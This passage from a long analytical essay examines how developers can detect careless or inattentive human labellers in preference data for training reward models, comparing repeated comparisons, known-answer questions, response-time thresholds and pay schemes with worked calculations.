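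It is hard to tell how many non-traders have a real preference. *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, a study of out-of-hours care from family doctors, found that 45% of respondents had a dominant preference, most commonly for a doctor who seemed to listen. Deleting nearly half the sample would have been drastic, and wanting a doctor who listens is reasonable. But some of these respondents did not rank their dominant attribute as the most important when asked directly, which casts doubt on whether the preference was real. They may have used the attribute as a shortcut. Or the options may have differed so much on that attribute, and so little on the others, that it decided every choice without being the most important in general.

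Evidence from travel surveys is more favourable. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) compared people whose choices always followed one attribute with people who traded it against others. A larger share of the first group said that the attribute had been decisive for them. This could reflect a real preference, but it could also reflect a shortcut, since someone who compared only prices because it was quicker could truthfully say that price had decided their choices.

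There is also a reasonable case for excluding these respondents. Someone who ignores the price entirely has no definite amount that they would pay for a shorter journey, so including them in an average of such amounts can make the average meaningless. In Norwegian data on travel choices, keeping mutually inconsistent choices substantially raised the estimated value of saving time. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, analysed four datasets and found that how researchers identify and handle these patterns can affect the results. They criticise the usual procedures as rather ad hoc. Their findings are a reason not to ignore the patterns or delete them by a rule of thumb.

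In preference data, there is a strong case for excluding labellers who always choose the same position, but a weak one for excluding those who always choose text with the same property. When response order is random, the left-picker's 50 labels contain almost no information, so a developer loses little by dropping them. But suppose 10 labellers out of 100 always choose the shorter response because they dislike padding, while the other 90 split evenly on length. The shorter response then wins 55% of comparisons. Removing the 10 labellers reduces this to 50%, and the reward model learns nothing about a preference that a tenth of the labellers consistently held.

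Reuning and Plutzer suggest analysing the data with and without the straight-liners. If removing them moves many estimates towards zero, the group probably contained many careful people. A developer could similarly train a reward model with and without the labellers suspected of carelessness. Careless labels that don't depend on the responses shrink the score gaps between responses, so removing them should widen the gaps. If the gaps shrink instead, the removed labellers were probably contributing a consistent preference. That preference could still have been a shortcut, since removing people who always choose the shorter response without reading it would also shrink the gap in favour of brevity.

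When the suspicious answers are confined to one set of questions, Reuning and Plutzer prefer to treat only those answers as missing and keep the rest. The equivalent for a labeller would be to drop only the block of comparisons in which they always chose the left response.

### What random order leaves unsettled

Randomizing the order of responses can't show whether a constant answer is meaningless if the answer doesn't refer to a side. A labeller who rates every response 4 out of 5 gives the same ratings wherever the responses appear. Asking labellers to rate a fault as well as merits can help, because a labeller who gives a response 4 for both "concise" and "padded" has contradicted themselves. This doesn't help when the constant answer is the middle of the scale. In Reuning and Plutzer's simulations with a neutral option and good questions, 4.0% of careful respondents chose neutral throughout,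 and reversing one or two statements didn't change that figure.

Safety labelling produces even more constant answers that are valid. Suppose labellers check each pair for harmful content, and only 2% of pairs contain any. A careful labeller has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of answering "both harmless" to 50 pairs in a row. If 5% of labellers are careless and always press "both harmless", only about 13% of the labellers with constant answers will be careless. Reuning and Plutzer found something similar when they simulated questions about how often people experience discrimination, where "never" is a common and truthful answer. Between 43% and 63% of careful respondents gave the same answer to all four questions. Careful labellers would eventually give a different answer if they saw more of these mostly harmless pairs, but they would do so much sooner if the set included a few pairs known to contain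 harmful text.

A tie also remains a tie when the two responses are swapped. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri et al., 2023) models a rater who scores each item internally and calls two items equal when their scores differ by less than a cutoff. If a project compares two versions of the same chatbot, the differences in most pairs may be smaller than a careful labeller's cutoff. Other people's verdicts on the same pairs give some guidance, but someone who calls 90% of them ties when others call 30% ties may simply have a higher cutoff. Health economists face a similar problem with people who decline every option offered. *Modelling non-demanders in discrete choice experiments* treats them as people who may not want the care on offer, and models their answers.

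If a platform always shows the new model's response on the left and the old model's on the right, a labeller who prefers the new model and one who always presses left produce the same record. If d in the formula above now stands for the side of the new model, it is +1 in every comparison, so the developer can estimate the sum of β and w but not how much each contributes. Collecting another 10,000 labels in the same order would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. To estimate each one, the developer has to shuffle the sides in new comparisons or show some of the old ones again with the sides swapped.

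When a labeller has made only a few comparisons, their answers can look constant by chance, in content as well as position. Suppose a labeller weighs brevity against accuracy and chooses the shorter response 80% of the time. After five comparisons, there is a 33% chance that they have chosen the shorter response every time and seem to consider nothing else. After 50 comparisons, the chance is about 1 in 70,000. Rouwendal and Blaeij make the same point about travel and other choices in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*. They show that the logit model, the economists' version of the logistic formula, is compatible with seemingly lexicographic answers and predicts how often they should occur. A developer could compare the number of labellers who always choose the shorter response with the number the model predicts, and look for a special explanation only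 if there are more than expected.

The hardest case is a long, consistent record like that of the short-picker, who chose the shorter response in 48 of 50 pairs. Because the responses appeared in random order, the record shows that the labels depend on the text, but the labeller could have chosen just by glancing at the length. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, point out that people who never trade one attribute for another may not have been offered the right trade-offs. The short-picker may have judged 50 pairs in which both responses were correct, and so had no reason to choose a longer one. A developer could follow up with pairs in which the shorter response leaves out more and more of what the user asked for. Someone with a strong preference for brevity should eventually switch, while someone who only glances at the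 length will keep choosing the shorter response even when it doesn't answer the question.

Researchers can also ask labellers to explain their choices aloud. *Rationalising the 'irrational'* used this method to check how well the standard tests in a discrete choice experiment detect real violations of economic theory. The method is slow, though, and labellers who know someone is listening may read more carefully than usual.

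A rater may sincerely follow a content rule that the developer doesn't want the reward model to learn. Narimanzadeh and colleagues model a rater's taste as a list of weights on the features of an item, and the researcher may want some of those weights to be zero. They cite crowdsourced labels of toxic comments that were associated with terms related to race and LGBTQ topics. Some of those raters may have read every comment and answered honestly. Likewise, if the rater who picks short responses turns out to read every response, the preference is real, but the developer still has to decide how much brevity should count.

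## Asking the same comparison twice

Randomising the order can show that a labeller's choices depend on the text, but not whether the labeller would make the same choices again. A developer can test this by repeating some comparisons. Liu and colleagues compare this method with the more common check, in which an expert reviews a sample of each labeller's work. They later use the results to design bonus contracts.

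### Why expert audits need so many comparisons

Suppose a company wants labellers to judge at least 95% of their pairs carefully, and penalises anyone who manages 80% or less. An auditor can make two mistakes: passing a careless labeller or penalising a careful one. If the auditor checks n labels, the chances of these two mistakes must add up to at least

½ × exp(−n × D)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the labels of the two kinds of labeller look on average. D is small when the population is split on most pairs, so the auditor then needs a large n.

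Liu and colleagues calculated this minimum for four public datasets. On PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, an auditor would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per labeller to make the errors reasonably rare. Skywork would require far fewer checks because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These are best-case figures, since they assume the auditor knows exactly what share of the population prefers each response. If a labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit would mean rechecking a few hundred of them. A company with enough experts for that could have them do the labelling instead, but someone would also have to check the experts' labels.

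In practice, the expert usually labels the same pairs and the auditor counts how often the two agree:

P(labeller agrees with expert) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Here η is the labeller's effort rate, p is the share of the population that prefers response 1, and pₑ is the chance that the expert prefers it. If p and pₑ are both 0.7, a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 agrees 56.4% of the time. If the population is evenly split, both agree with the expert 50% of the time, so the audit gives no information about effort.

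### Using labellers as their own experts

Someone who dislikes long answers will probably still dislike them next week, even if half the population disagrees. Their own earlier choice can therefore be a better standard than an expert's choice.

Liu and colleagues assume that a labeller who isn't reading flips a coin both times, so the two choices match half the time. A labeller who is reading may also be unsure. They write δ for the chance that a careful labeller ends up guessing on the repeat, which makes careful choices differ with probability δ/2. Combining the two cases gives

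P(same choice both times) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.2, a fully careful labeller repeats their choice 90% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 does so 82% of the time. A developer needs about 120 repeats to tell them apart with the usual 5% chance of passing the less careful labeller and 80% chance of passing the careful one. A rule requiring at least 106 matches out of 120 would pass about 4% of labellers with η = 0.8 and 78% of fully careful ones.

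The next table applies the same error rates to audits and repeats.

| Check | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, p = pₑ = 0.7 | 58% | 56.4% | About 5,900 |
| Expert audit, p = pₑ = 0.9 | 82% | 75.6% | About 260 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.4 | 80% | 74% | About 310 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.2 | 90% | 82% | About 120 |
| Repeats, δ = 0 | 100% | 90% | 29 |

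Repeats usually do better in these examples, but the result depends heavily on δ, which Liu and colleagues treat as unrelated to p. That assumption is reasonable if the population splits because tastes differ, since each person can still be sure of their own choice. But a population can also split because the two responses are almost equally good, and then a careful labeller may well choose differently the second time. Liu and colleagues describe the preference in most PKU pairs as vague. If individual labellers also find those pairs vague, δ will be high on the dataset where repeats seem to have the largest advantage over audits.

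Even 120 repeats may be too many. MultiPref's labellers judged an average of 225 pairs each, so the repeats would add more than half to their work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items so that people don't remember their answer. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who never reads. If labellers must give matching answers on at least 15 of 20 repeats, and δ = 0.2, 99% of fully careful labellers pass and only 2% of those who answer at random do. But 86% of labellers with η = 0.8 also pass, so the rule rarely catches people who skip one pair in five.

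### Repeats with the sides swapped

The formula fails for labellers who press the same button whenever they aren't reading. Someone who always presses left will choose the same response when a comparison is repeated in the same order, but will choose the other response in a swapped repeat, where the two responses change places.

| Labeller | Same response chosen, order unchanged | Same response chosen, sides swapped |
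|---|---|---|
| Careful (δ = 0.2) | 90% | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always presses left | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% |

If the order stays the same, pressing left can make a labeller look more careful than they are. Suppose someone reads 80% of pairs and presses left on the rest, skipping the same pairs both times. They repeat 0.8 × 90% + 20% = 92% of their choices, compared with 90% for a fully careful labeller. If they read only half the pairs, they repeat 95%. Swapping the sides lowers these figures to 72% and 45%. A developer who uses unchanged repeats to decide whom to keep could therefore favour the least careful labellers.

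Failed swapped repeats can also hint at why the labeller failed. Because the responses have swapped sides, a labeller who picks a different response the second time has pressed the same side twice. The failures of a labeller who guesses at random should split about evenly between left-left and right-right, while those of one who always presses left will all be left-left. If a labeller guesses at random and fails ten swapped repeats, the chance that all ten failures are on the same side is 1 in 512. However, a careful labeller who defaults to the left on close pairs would also fail left-left, so it matters which pairs they failed on.

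The formula also assumes that labellers put the same effort into both showings of a pair. If they decide afresh each time whether to read, the probability that both choices are careful is only η², and η = 0.8 gives 76% agreement instead of 82%. About 45 repeats would then be enough to find careless labellers, because they would be easier to detect. But a developer who used the original formula would underestimate how often these labellers read.

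Neither kind of repeat can identify a labeller who always picks the longer response. Their choices depend on the text and never change between repeats, so they score higher on consistency than someone who reads everything and occasionally changes their mind.

### How consistent people have been

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each pair of responses on a smartphone. They repeated 10% of the pairs, about 1,970 in all, with the order of the responses swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and they concluded that position bias was very low.

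A much smaller study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), found more changes. It asked people to compare two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 repeats, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called the response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

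It would be wrong to conclude from this that the second group made less effort, because the studies differ in several ways:

- **Who gave the verdict.** Watts and colleagues took the majority of three people, which is more stable than one person's choice. If each person independently picks a given response 90% of the time, one person's choices match in 82% of repeats, but the majority verdicts match in 95%. A single labeller who always presses left could also go unnoticed if the other two agree.
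- **How much the responses differed.** *PARIKSHA* compared strong models with weak ones that produced poor text in some of the languages. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the same model wrote both responses, although the researchers chose pairs with substantial differences.
- **How ties counted.** A tie that stayed a tie counted as consistent in *PARIKSHA*. In the memory study, all 75 repeats began with a preference, so a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure.
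- **What labellers had to do.** *PARIKSHA*'s labellers gave a spoken reason for each choice, which may have made them read more carefully.

The 68% figure is also imprecise. With 75 repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and the range should be wider because only ten people took part. The difference between "much" and "slightly" better could be due to chance, but the researchers relied on it when they limited their reward-model experiments to 291 pairs with a clear preference.

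If all ten people read carefully and the formula applied, 68% agreement would imply δ = 0.64. Finding a labeller with η = 0.8 would then take about 1,100 repeats, so the method would be impractical for individual labellers on material like this.

### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

Wu switched some of people's choices to see whether they would notice, instead of asking them to choose again. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

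Switches were reported in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One person had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. On the next page they praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. The reasons people gave for choices they hadn't made were as long as their other reasons and took about as much time to write. A developer who checks only whether an explanation looks plausible could therefore accept one that has nothing to do with the original choice.

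Participants may notice a switch without reporting it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% showed some awareness of the switches, including nine who had not reported any at the time. Someone paid to explain a choice may be reluctant to say that the form shows the wrong one. Some explanations also matched the response the participant had originally chosen, so these participants may have remembered more than they reported.

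The switch was hard to spot because participants saw only one response, without an A or B label, when explaining their choice. They could notice it only by remembering which response they had chosen.

Wu interprets the result as evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how often people would choose differently if they saw both responses again. A person can forget a choice and still make the same one again for the same reasons. Wu also cites research in which false feedback about which face people had chosen influenced their later choices, so a repeated comparison shouldn't remind labellers of what they chose before.

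### Four explanations for inconsistent answers

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before combining it with other people's answers. They sort answers into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | Very different answers where there is little to have a preference about | Exclude the answer or reduce its weight |
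| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers that change with the wording or with the quality the person focuses on | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, misuse of the scale or inattention | Illogical answers, such as a high rating for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen labellers |
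| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully settled | Stable answers, or moderate changes on a question of values | Train on it |

They looked for these types in PRISM by searching for cases where one person had rated similar material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs. Of these, 44 involved identical prompts and responses from the same model, with an average difference of 35 points. They attributed 25 of the 44 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

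In one constructed preference, the same person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They could have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. In one artefact, a reply that only repeated the user's words received a 47 and a 1. The person probably hadn't read it when they gave it the 47.

These 44 cases do not show how common each type is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They leave out people with no opinion who happened to give similar ratings twice, as well as the many people with stable preferences. The original 136 cases are also a poor measure of inconsistency, because only 65 of them involved the same response, and a person may have good reason to rate two different responses to the same prompt differently.

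The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated, giving 673 pairs of ratings from 100 people. The researchers judged three of the prompt pairs to be equivalent and said which prompt should seem more harmful in the other four. For the equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. For the others, the prompt expected to seem less harmful was rated more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of the rating pairs.

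One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. The researchers treat the two requests as equivalent, but people rated the first 15 points more harmful on average. The other two equivalent pairs differed by about one point or less on average. Random carelessness would not consistently raise the ratings of one request over the other, so something in the wording must have affected people. They may have reacted to superficial phrasing, as the researchers believe, or seen a real difference between the requests.

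### Whether inattention explains the inconsistency

This shared reaction to wording is the study's best evidence that inattention isn't the whole explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. They report that labellers do not divide neatly into consistent and inconsistent groups, which counts against blaming a few careless people but would also be true if most people paid attention only some of the time. Their reported link between content and type of inconsistency is weak evidence, because they had used the content to help decide the type.

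They also argue that inconsistency can change the conclusions people draw about harm from a dataset. Removing the less consistent half of PluriHarms labellers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. If inconsistent labellers really are more lenient, adding labels would not cancel out their effect.

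But this analysis did not measure consistency with repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of a random set of their ratings

Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful person may reasonably vary their ratings. Someone who rated every prompt on a theme 100 but varied their ratings elsewhere would get a ratio of zero for that theme, the best possible score. A constant answer therefore counts as evidence of a valid preference, whether or not the person read the prompts.

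The scale's upper limit of 100 could also contribute to the link with higher harm ratings. Suppose a lenient labeller gives 40, 60 and 80 to the three prompts in each of three serious themes, and 0, 20 and 40 to those in a mild theme. A stricter labeller adds 50 points to each rating, up to the limit, giving 90, 100 and 100 in the serious themes and 50, 70 and 90 in the mild one. The two labellers differ only in strictness, yet the average ratio is 0.65 for the lenient labeller and 0.53 for the strict one. With equal numbers of serious and mild themes, the strict labeller would have the higher ratio. The effect of the limit therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and it may explain only part of the link.

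The 18.6% figure also needs to be compared with the result for a random half of the labellers. The researchers sampled five people at a time and took the majority, so even a random half would change some verdicts on prompts rated close to 50. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent labellers improves a reward model.

### What a failed repeat shows

Choosing differently on one repeated comparison is weak evidence of low effort. With δ = 0.2, a careful labeller fails a repeat 10% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. If 5% of labellers are coin-flippers and the rest are careful, a labeller who fails one repeat has a 21% chance of being a coin-flipper. A labeller who fails three out of three has an 87% chance.

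That figure assumes pairs of ordinary difficulty. If the pairs were so close that even careful labellers fail 45% of the time, three failures out of three raise the chance to only about 7%. Developers should therefore check how other labellers did on the same pairs. If many labellers change their choice on one pair, the responses are probably close or the instructions unclear. If one labeller keeps changing their choice on pairs that others judge consistently, low effort becomes more likely.

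Lack of opinion is harder to identify. Suppose a labeller is consistent on travel and cooking but matches their earlier choices only half the time on legal questions. They may read the legal responses and have no basis for choosing, or they may choose without reading because the responses are difficult. Repeating comparisons with the response order swapped could reveal a habit of picking one side, but if the labeller guesses at random, the results look the same under both explanations. The developer can leave the legal labels out of the training data either way. To decide whether to give the labeller different topics or warn them about their effort, the developer needs evidence about whether they read the responses.

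## Known-answer questions, response times and pay

When a labeller keeps guessing on legal questions, a developer needs to know whether they read the responses first. Known-answer questions can help, because anyone who reads both responses should get them right. Response times can help too, because reading two long answers takes a while. A company can also base pay on these measures, so that careful labellers earn more than those who click through without reading.

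### Choosing pairs with a known answer

Unlike a photograph of a cat, most pairs of chatbot responses have no correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for a pair used as a check. Almost everyone should choose the same response, and the pair should look like the others so that labellers treat it the same way.

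In one pair they used, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. One response advises against it and suggests talking to friends or a therapist, and the other recommends posting hurtful comments. Someone told to choose the safer response should easily pick the first. They consider a pair of similar essays on the history of the bed unsuitable because a careful reader might prefer either.

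To find suitable pairs, they use an existing reward model. Its scores give a probability p̂ that people prefer response 1, and they calculate

certainty = 2 × |p̂ − ½|

This is 0 when the model expects an even split and 1 when it has no doubt. They tested the method on six preference datasets with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. (GPT-4, not people, supplied the ratings for one of the six.)

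An answer key that careful labellers agree with on only 90% of questions is not good enough, because just 12% of those labellers would get 20 out of 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidate questions, which would help. The experts should also look for misleading cues, such as length. A reward model that favours long answers may be most certain about pairs where the better response is also longer, and a labeller who always picks the longer response would get those right.

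### How many questions, and how hard

Suppose careful labellers get 95% of the questions right. A labeller who reads a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest will then be right with probability ½ + 0.45η, which is 95% for someone who reads every pair, 86% for someone with η = 0.8 and 50% for someone who never reads.

Two questions are too few, since a quarter of labellers who guess would get both right. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 17, 98% of careful labellers pass, but only about 0.1% of those who guess throughout. However, 70% of labellers who skip one pair in five (η = 0.8) also pass. Catching most of them takes about 70 questions, where a pass mark of 65 would pass 86% of careful labellers and 6% of those who skip one pair in five. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions, which fits this calculation.

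The questions also need to be hard enough. Liu and colleagues describe a second kind of carelessness, in which someone looks at every pair but not very closely. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this shrinks the score gap by a factor θ between 0 and 1:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(θ × (r₁ − r₂))

At θ = ½, a labeller chooses the better response 67% of the time on a pair that careful people would decide 80% to 20%, and 99% of the time on a pair they would decide 99.99% to 0.01%. The two questions in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were about as easy as the second pair, according to the reward model they used, so someone who skimmed everything would almost certainly have passed. On a pair that 95% of careful people would decide the same way, the skimmer would be right 81% of the time. Slightly harder questions are therefore better at detecting skimming, though careful labellers will also miss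 a few.

### How labellers recognise the questions

Some checks are easy to spot because they contain an instruction, such as "select Response 2". Labellers learn to recognise others because the platform reuses them. Liu and colleagues warn that labellers can attack a system that has too few known-answer questions.

Suppose each labeller judges 200 pairs drawn at random from 100,000, plus the same 20 known-answer questions as everyone else. Two labellers who compare their pairs will find that they share all 20 known-answer questions but, on average, only 0.4 ordinary pairs. They could then read the shared pairs carefully and click through the rest. If the platform instead drew each person's 20 questions at random from a pool of 500, the two would share an average of only 0.8 known-answer questions, and a shared pair would be a much weaker sign of a known-answer question.

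The two requirements partly conflict, even with a larger pool. In a dataset where most pairs are close, a pair with an obvious answer stands out. Even a labeller who doesn't suspect a check may read the easy pairs properly and give up on the hard ones, as Krosnick's theory predicts. Known-answer questions will therefore tend to overestimate the care labellers take over the rest of the work.

### An experiment with 90 labellers

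Liu and colleagues tested their questions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person was asked to choose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half the group, the checks looked like any other pair. The other half saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt telling them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right.

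The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers. With ordinary-looking checks, people who got both right averaged 92.2% on the other pairs and people who missed at least one averaged 81.1%, a gap of 11.1 percentage points. With the added instruction, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7.0 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking checks are better at identifying good labellers.

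This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The difference between the two gaps was 4 points, and its standard error would be about 7 points if ten of the 45 people in each half failed. The instructed checks were also confusing. In the pair about the ex, the added sentence told people to select the response that recommended hurtful comments, although the page had asked for the safer one. Some of those who failed may have been following the main instructions.

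### People asked to answer carelessly

Signs of carelessness are hard to test because researchers rarely know who was careless. To get around this, Leiner had one group answer a questionnaire normally and asked another to answer the same questionnaire badly. He did this in four online surveys of members of an unpaid academic panel. The first two surveys were about politics, the third about stress and the fourth about communication with managers.

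In the first two, Leiner invited the groups separately and gave the second group various instructions, including to answer carelessly or to fake their answers. In the last two, he randomly assigned people to the groups and asked the careless group to imagine that they only wanted to enter the prize draw. At the end, he asked them to report honestly how they had answered, and he removed the 12% to 23% who had been too careful.

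For each sign, Leiner flagged as many records as there were careless ones and counted how many of the careless records he had caught:

| Study | Careless and normal records | Caught by chance | Caught by completion time | Caught by longest run | Caught by low variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 and 621 | 19% | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2 | 122 and 10,580 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 26% |
| 3 | 368 and 438 | 46% | 88% | 48% | 63% |
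| 4 | 321 and 723 | 31% | 85% | 40% | 57% |

The last two columns measure straight-lining, and low variation means a small standard deviation within each grid. Completion time did best in every study, although low variation nearly matched it in the second. The longest run was barely better than chance in the third. According to Leiner, completion time did best because careless people behave in different ways but nearly all want to save time.

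Completion time would probably work less well on a labelling platform than it did in these results. The careless group were acting, and may have been more careless than someone whose attention drifts. They also had no reason to hide what they were doing, whereas a paid labeller who knows the platform records response times can look at their phone for a minute before clicking.

Deliberate faking was much harder to detect. In the first study, Leiner could identify 35% of the people told to fake their answers from their completion time, compared with 18% by chance. He could identify 50% from the number of unanswered questions, but the instructions told fakers to reveal nothing true about themselves, so some may have just left questions blank. In the larger second study, he could identify no more than about 11% with any indicator. Leiner also examined a survey that internet trolls had publicly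 promised to disrupt. He could identify them from their arrival time and the page they came from, but none of his indicators separated them well from other respondents. He doubts that attention checks would have worked either, because making up a believable answer requires reading the question.

Checks inside the questionnaire had mixed success in identifying careless respondents. One check hid an instruction in a block of text. In the third study, 365 of the 368 careless respondents failed it, but so did 347 of the 852 normal respondents. If 5% of respondents were careless, only about 11% of those who failed the check would be careless. These false positives matter because researchers delete data partly on the basis of attention checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

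Three absurd statements, including "My supervisor was born on February 30th", worked better. They caught 92% of careless respondents in the fourth study, slightly more than completion time did, though Leiner tried them only once. Like known-answer questions, they appear among ordinary items and have one reasonable answer.

### Why different signs flag different people

Meade and Craig (2012) compared seventeen indicators of careless answering among 438 people. According to Leiner, they found only weak to moderate correlations between the indicators. Some of the indicators may have been poor, but we would also expect weak correlations if people are careless in different ways, such as ticking the same column, clicking at random or leaving questions blank.

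Meade and Craig could not easily tell these explanations apart, because they had no independent record of who was careless. They favoured measures of inconsistency, along with absurd statements and people's own reports of their diligence. Measures of inconsistency did poorly in Leiner's studies, and one did worse than chance in three of the four. Questionnaire length may explain some of this disagreement. Meade and Craig used a personality inventory of about 400 items, while Leiner's questionnaires had 65 to 85 items in grids, which gave people far fewer chances to contradict themselves.

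A careless labeller may not fail every check. Someone who always presses left may work at a normal speed, and someone who guesses in two seconds may choose left and right about equally often. Requiring two signs before acting would protect careful labellers but miss many careless ones. Leiner suggests combining the signs, using each to flag only people who are extreme on that measure.

### Fast answers from careful labellers

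A fast answer may mean that the labeller didn't read, or that the choice was easy. Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence that stops when one side has enough. In the simplest version of this model, the average time to decide, relative to the time for two equally good options, is

relative deciding time = (2p − 1) / (g/2)

Here p is the chance of choosing the better option and g = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model. The relative time is 87% when p is 0.8 and 43% when p is 0.99. A labeller with a very strong preference would decide in less than half the time, so a developer who deleted the fastest labels could be deleting the clearest preferences.

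A quick decision could be useful to a reward model if the labeller has read the responses, because it suggests a larger score gap than the choice alone does. If they haven't read them, the speed is a reason to ignore the label. Survey researchers have seen both cases. Leiner notes that in interviews, where someone reads the questions aloud, researchers found slower answers less reliable. He also warns against judging answers by speed where experts can answer faster, which would apply to a programmer comparing two short pieces of code.

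However, a strong preference mostly shortens the time spent deciding, and a labeller first has to read. This suggests a minimum time based on length. Many adults read around 240 words a minute, so a limit based on 500 words a minute would allow for fast readers:

minimum seconds = 60 × words in both responses / 500

The two necklace responses from MultiPref total 409 words, and reading both takes at least 49 seconds. Reading two 900-word answers about a slow database query takes at least 216 seconds, so someone who chose between them in 40 seconds cannot have read both in full.

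A labeller who answers faster than the minimum response time may still have read carefully enough to judge the pair. If one response opens by refusing a harmless request, or is in the wrong language, a careful labeller can reject it after a sentence. One fast label is therefore weak evidence of low effort. A developer could count how often a labeller falls below the minimum and check whether this happens mainly on pairs with an obvious early difference.

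Another useful check is whether a labeller's times rise with the length of the pair. For someone reading 240 words a minute, each extra 100 words adds 25 seconds. The times of someone who clicks without reading will not rise, and a labeller who waits to look careful would have to adjust each wait to the pair's length. Unusually long times need separate treatment because people take breaks. Leiner replaced them with the typical time for the page.

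When several people judge the same pairs, a developer can compare their response times. Leiner's speed index divides the median time for each page by the person's own time, caps the result at 3 and averages it over all the pages. A value of 2 means the person was roughly twice as fast as the median. A cutoff of about 1.3 separated his groups best, but he recommends 2 in practice to remove fewer valid records. Comparing times pair by pair would also account for easy choices, which everyone should make faster. If most of the labellers are rushing, though, the median will fall and the index will miss them.

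### Labels written by a chatbot

A labeller can also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. It is hard to measure how often this happens because the label looks the same either way.

Known-answer questions are poorly suited to catching labellers who use a chatbot. If a reward model can identify the correct answer with near certainty, a chatbot usually will too. A chatbot given the full text can also follow an instruction to select Response 2, and can write a plausible reason for its choice. The labeller resembles the fakers in Leiner's studies, whose answers showed none of his signs of carelessness.

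Repeating pairs with the responses in swapped order may not help much either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had GPT-5.2 judge the 291 pairs with a clear preference in both orders, and it chose the same response both times on 78% of them. When people repeated such choices after three days, they chose the same response 74% of the time. The delay makes the two tests different, but a labeller who relied on GPT-5.2 could easily look as consistent as one who did the work.

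GPT-5.2's labels would have been poor records of what the participants wanted. It agreed with them on about 58% of pairs, and always choosing the response written without personal information would have matched them on 55%. It also chose the response that used personal information 67% of the time, compared with 45% for the participants. The test was hard because each person judged answers to their own questions. On pairs with a factual error, a chatbot might give better labels than a tired person. But a company that pays for human preferences would be training its reward model partly on another AI system's choices.

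A platform could record when labellers leave the page or paste text, although labellers could evade both checks by using a second device. Leiner also asks whether it is ethical to analyse data that people don't know they are providing. Telling labellers about the monitoring would resolve that concern and might discourage some of them from using a chatbot.

### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

A company can try to prevent careless work by paying for quality. Liu and colleagues analyse this in the second half of *How Humans Help LLMs*, which introduced the effort-rate model. The company chooses a pay rule, and the labeller then chooses the effort rate that best balances pay against effort. The company sees only the results of n checks, such as repeated comparisons, and not the effort itself.

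They compare two rules. Under a threshold bonus, the labeller receives a fixed sum for passing enough checks. Under linear pay, the amount rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Take the 20 known-answer questions from earlier, with either a $20 bonus for at least 17 correct answers or $2 for each correct answer:

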